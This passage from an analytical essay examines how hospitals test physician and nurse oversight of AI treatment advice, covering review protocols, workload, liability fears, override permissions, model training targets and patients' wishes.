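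Requiring the doctor to give a reason could easily backfire. If she has to explain only a refusal, refusing takes more work than accepting, and she will probably let more errors through. If she has to explain both, she may paste in the same sentence every time. It would be better to ask her, whether she accepts or refuses, for one finding from the patient that the screen does not show. The physicians in the simulation stared at unsafe advice without going back to the patient's data, and this question would make them go back to it.

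The hospital could also change who reviews. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI judge each case independently, and that a second person decide if they disagree. When recalculated on the ten datasets, this method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than ordinary AI advice. But it needed a second person in about 22% to 49% of cases, and it did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected only 47% of wrong answers. A hospital with a high *k* might reasonably prefer ordinary review despite its lower overall accuracy.

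### Awareness without a real choice

Suppose that when the simulation freezes, 30 of the 40 doctors correctly answer that the fluid might flood the patient's lungs, but only 16 change the order. The tool does well on awareness, but 14 doctors who knew of the danger let the treatment go ahead, and a better display would not help them.

Some may have run out of time. Physicians in the vignette study took a median of 106 seconds per case, and those in the simulation had about seven minutes. On a ward with thirty alerts a shift, spending four minutes on each would take two hours. A test that presents one patient at a time can't detect the effects of that workload. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team at his hospital were false, but that staff had to evaluate every one, which took them away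 from patients already known to be at high risk.

Others may have feared blame. In an experiment in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, nearly 75% of jurors found a failure of duty, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Michael Bernstein, lead author on an earlier experiment, as saying that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI.

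Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. When an AI had recommended standard treatment, participants rated the doctor's decision as more reasonable if the doctor had followed the advice. On a scale of 1 to 7, Americans gave average ratings of 5.45 for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended non-standard treatment, participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. These ratings of invented cases are not verdicts, but they suggest that following the software is rarely the riskier choice for the doctor.

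This can lead a well-informed doctor to accept advice she should refuse. Suppose what she has seen is ten times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. With *r* = 0.95 and *k* = 10, the threshold for overriding in the patient's interest is 1.9 times, so she should refuse. But if she expects twice as much blame for wrongly refusing as for wrongly accepting, the threshold that serves her own interest is 38 times, and she accepts. She understands the patient, and the screen has a "cancel" button, but the blame she expects from the hospital discourages her from acting on what she knows.

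Nurses may not even be able to override an alert themselves. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse who was sure that a sepsis alert had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override. Sterz and colleagues would say that she had epistemic access without causal power. Requiring approval can be sensible, since nurses may also be wrong. If approval is required, the test has to include the physician and the time it takes to reach one.

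Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends largely on a professional's relationships with colleagues, with the system's developers and with the people her decisions affect. On this view, the ability to oversee software is not a skill she can carry from one workplace to another. Banks expects confident AI output to make professionals less likely to consult one another, which would weaken the expertise that oversight needs.

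The simulation's evidence on that prediction is mixed. Physicians asked for a senior opinion more often after seeing unsafe advice (57% of cases) than before seeing any (40%), so the software prompted consultation rather than replacing it. But the experimenters asked them each time whether they wanted help, which does not happen on a busy ward. Colleagues can also make things worse, as when two junior doctors gave in to a "nurse" who argued for the unsafe treatment. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that nurses at a hospital with a sepsis tool learned to avoid calling doctors about alerts at certain times of day. A hospital should therefore test the whole chain from alert to treatment, including cases where someone senior confidently supports the wrong advice.

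### Goals and the patient's say

All these calculations depend on a definition of "correct". In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read about eight real patients and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the onset of sepsis under a standard definition. A model trained to predict that onset could do so accurately and still prompt treatment too late. A doctor might understand the model's output perfectly and be unable to change what it was trained to predict. Banks's point about developers matters here, because clinicians have to influence the choice of target before the hospital buys the tool.

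Aiming for survival is also a choice. The model that Sivaraman and colleagues tested recommended the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate among similar patients. Suppose an 84-year-old with advanced cancer has told her daughter that she does not want to go back to intensive care. The tool recommends vasopressors, which would require sending her there. The doctor may know everything about her blood pressure, infection and chances of survival, and still give her a treatment she would have refused.

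The hospital could add the patient's wishes to the list of things the doctor must perceive, and plant a test case in which the advice conflicts with them. That would show whether doctors notice the conflict, but it would still treat the patient as a source of information for someone else's decision. She does not appear in the tool's profile. To have a say, she or her daughter needs to hear what the software proposes and what it is meant to achieve, early enough to refuse.
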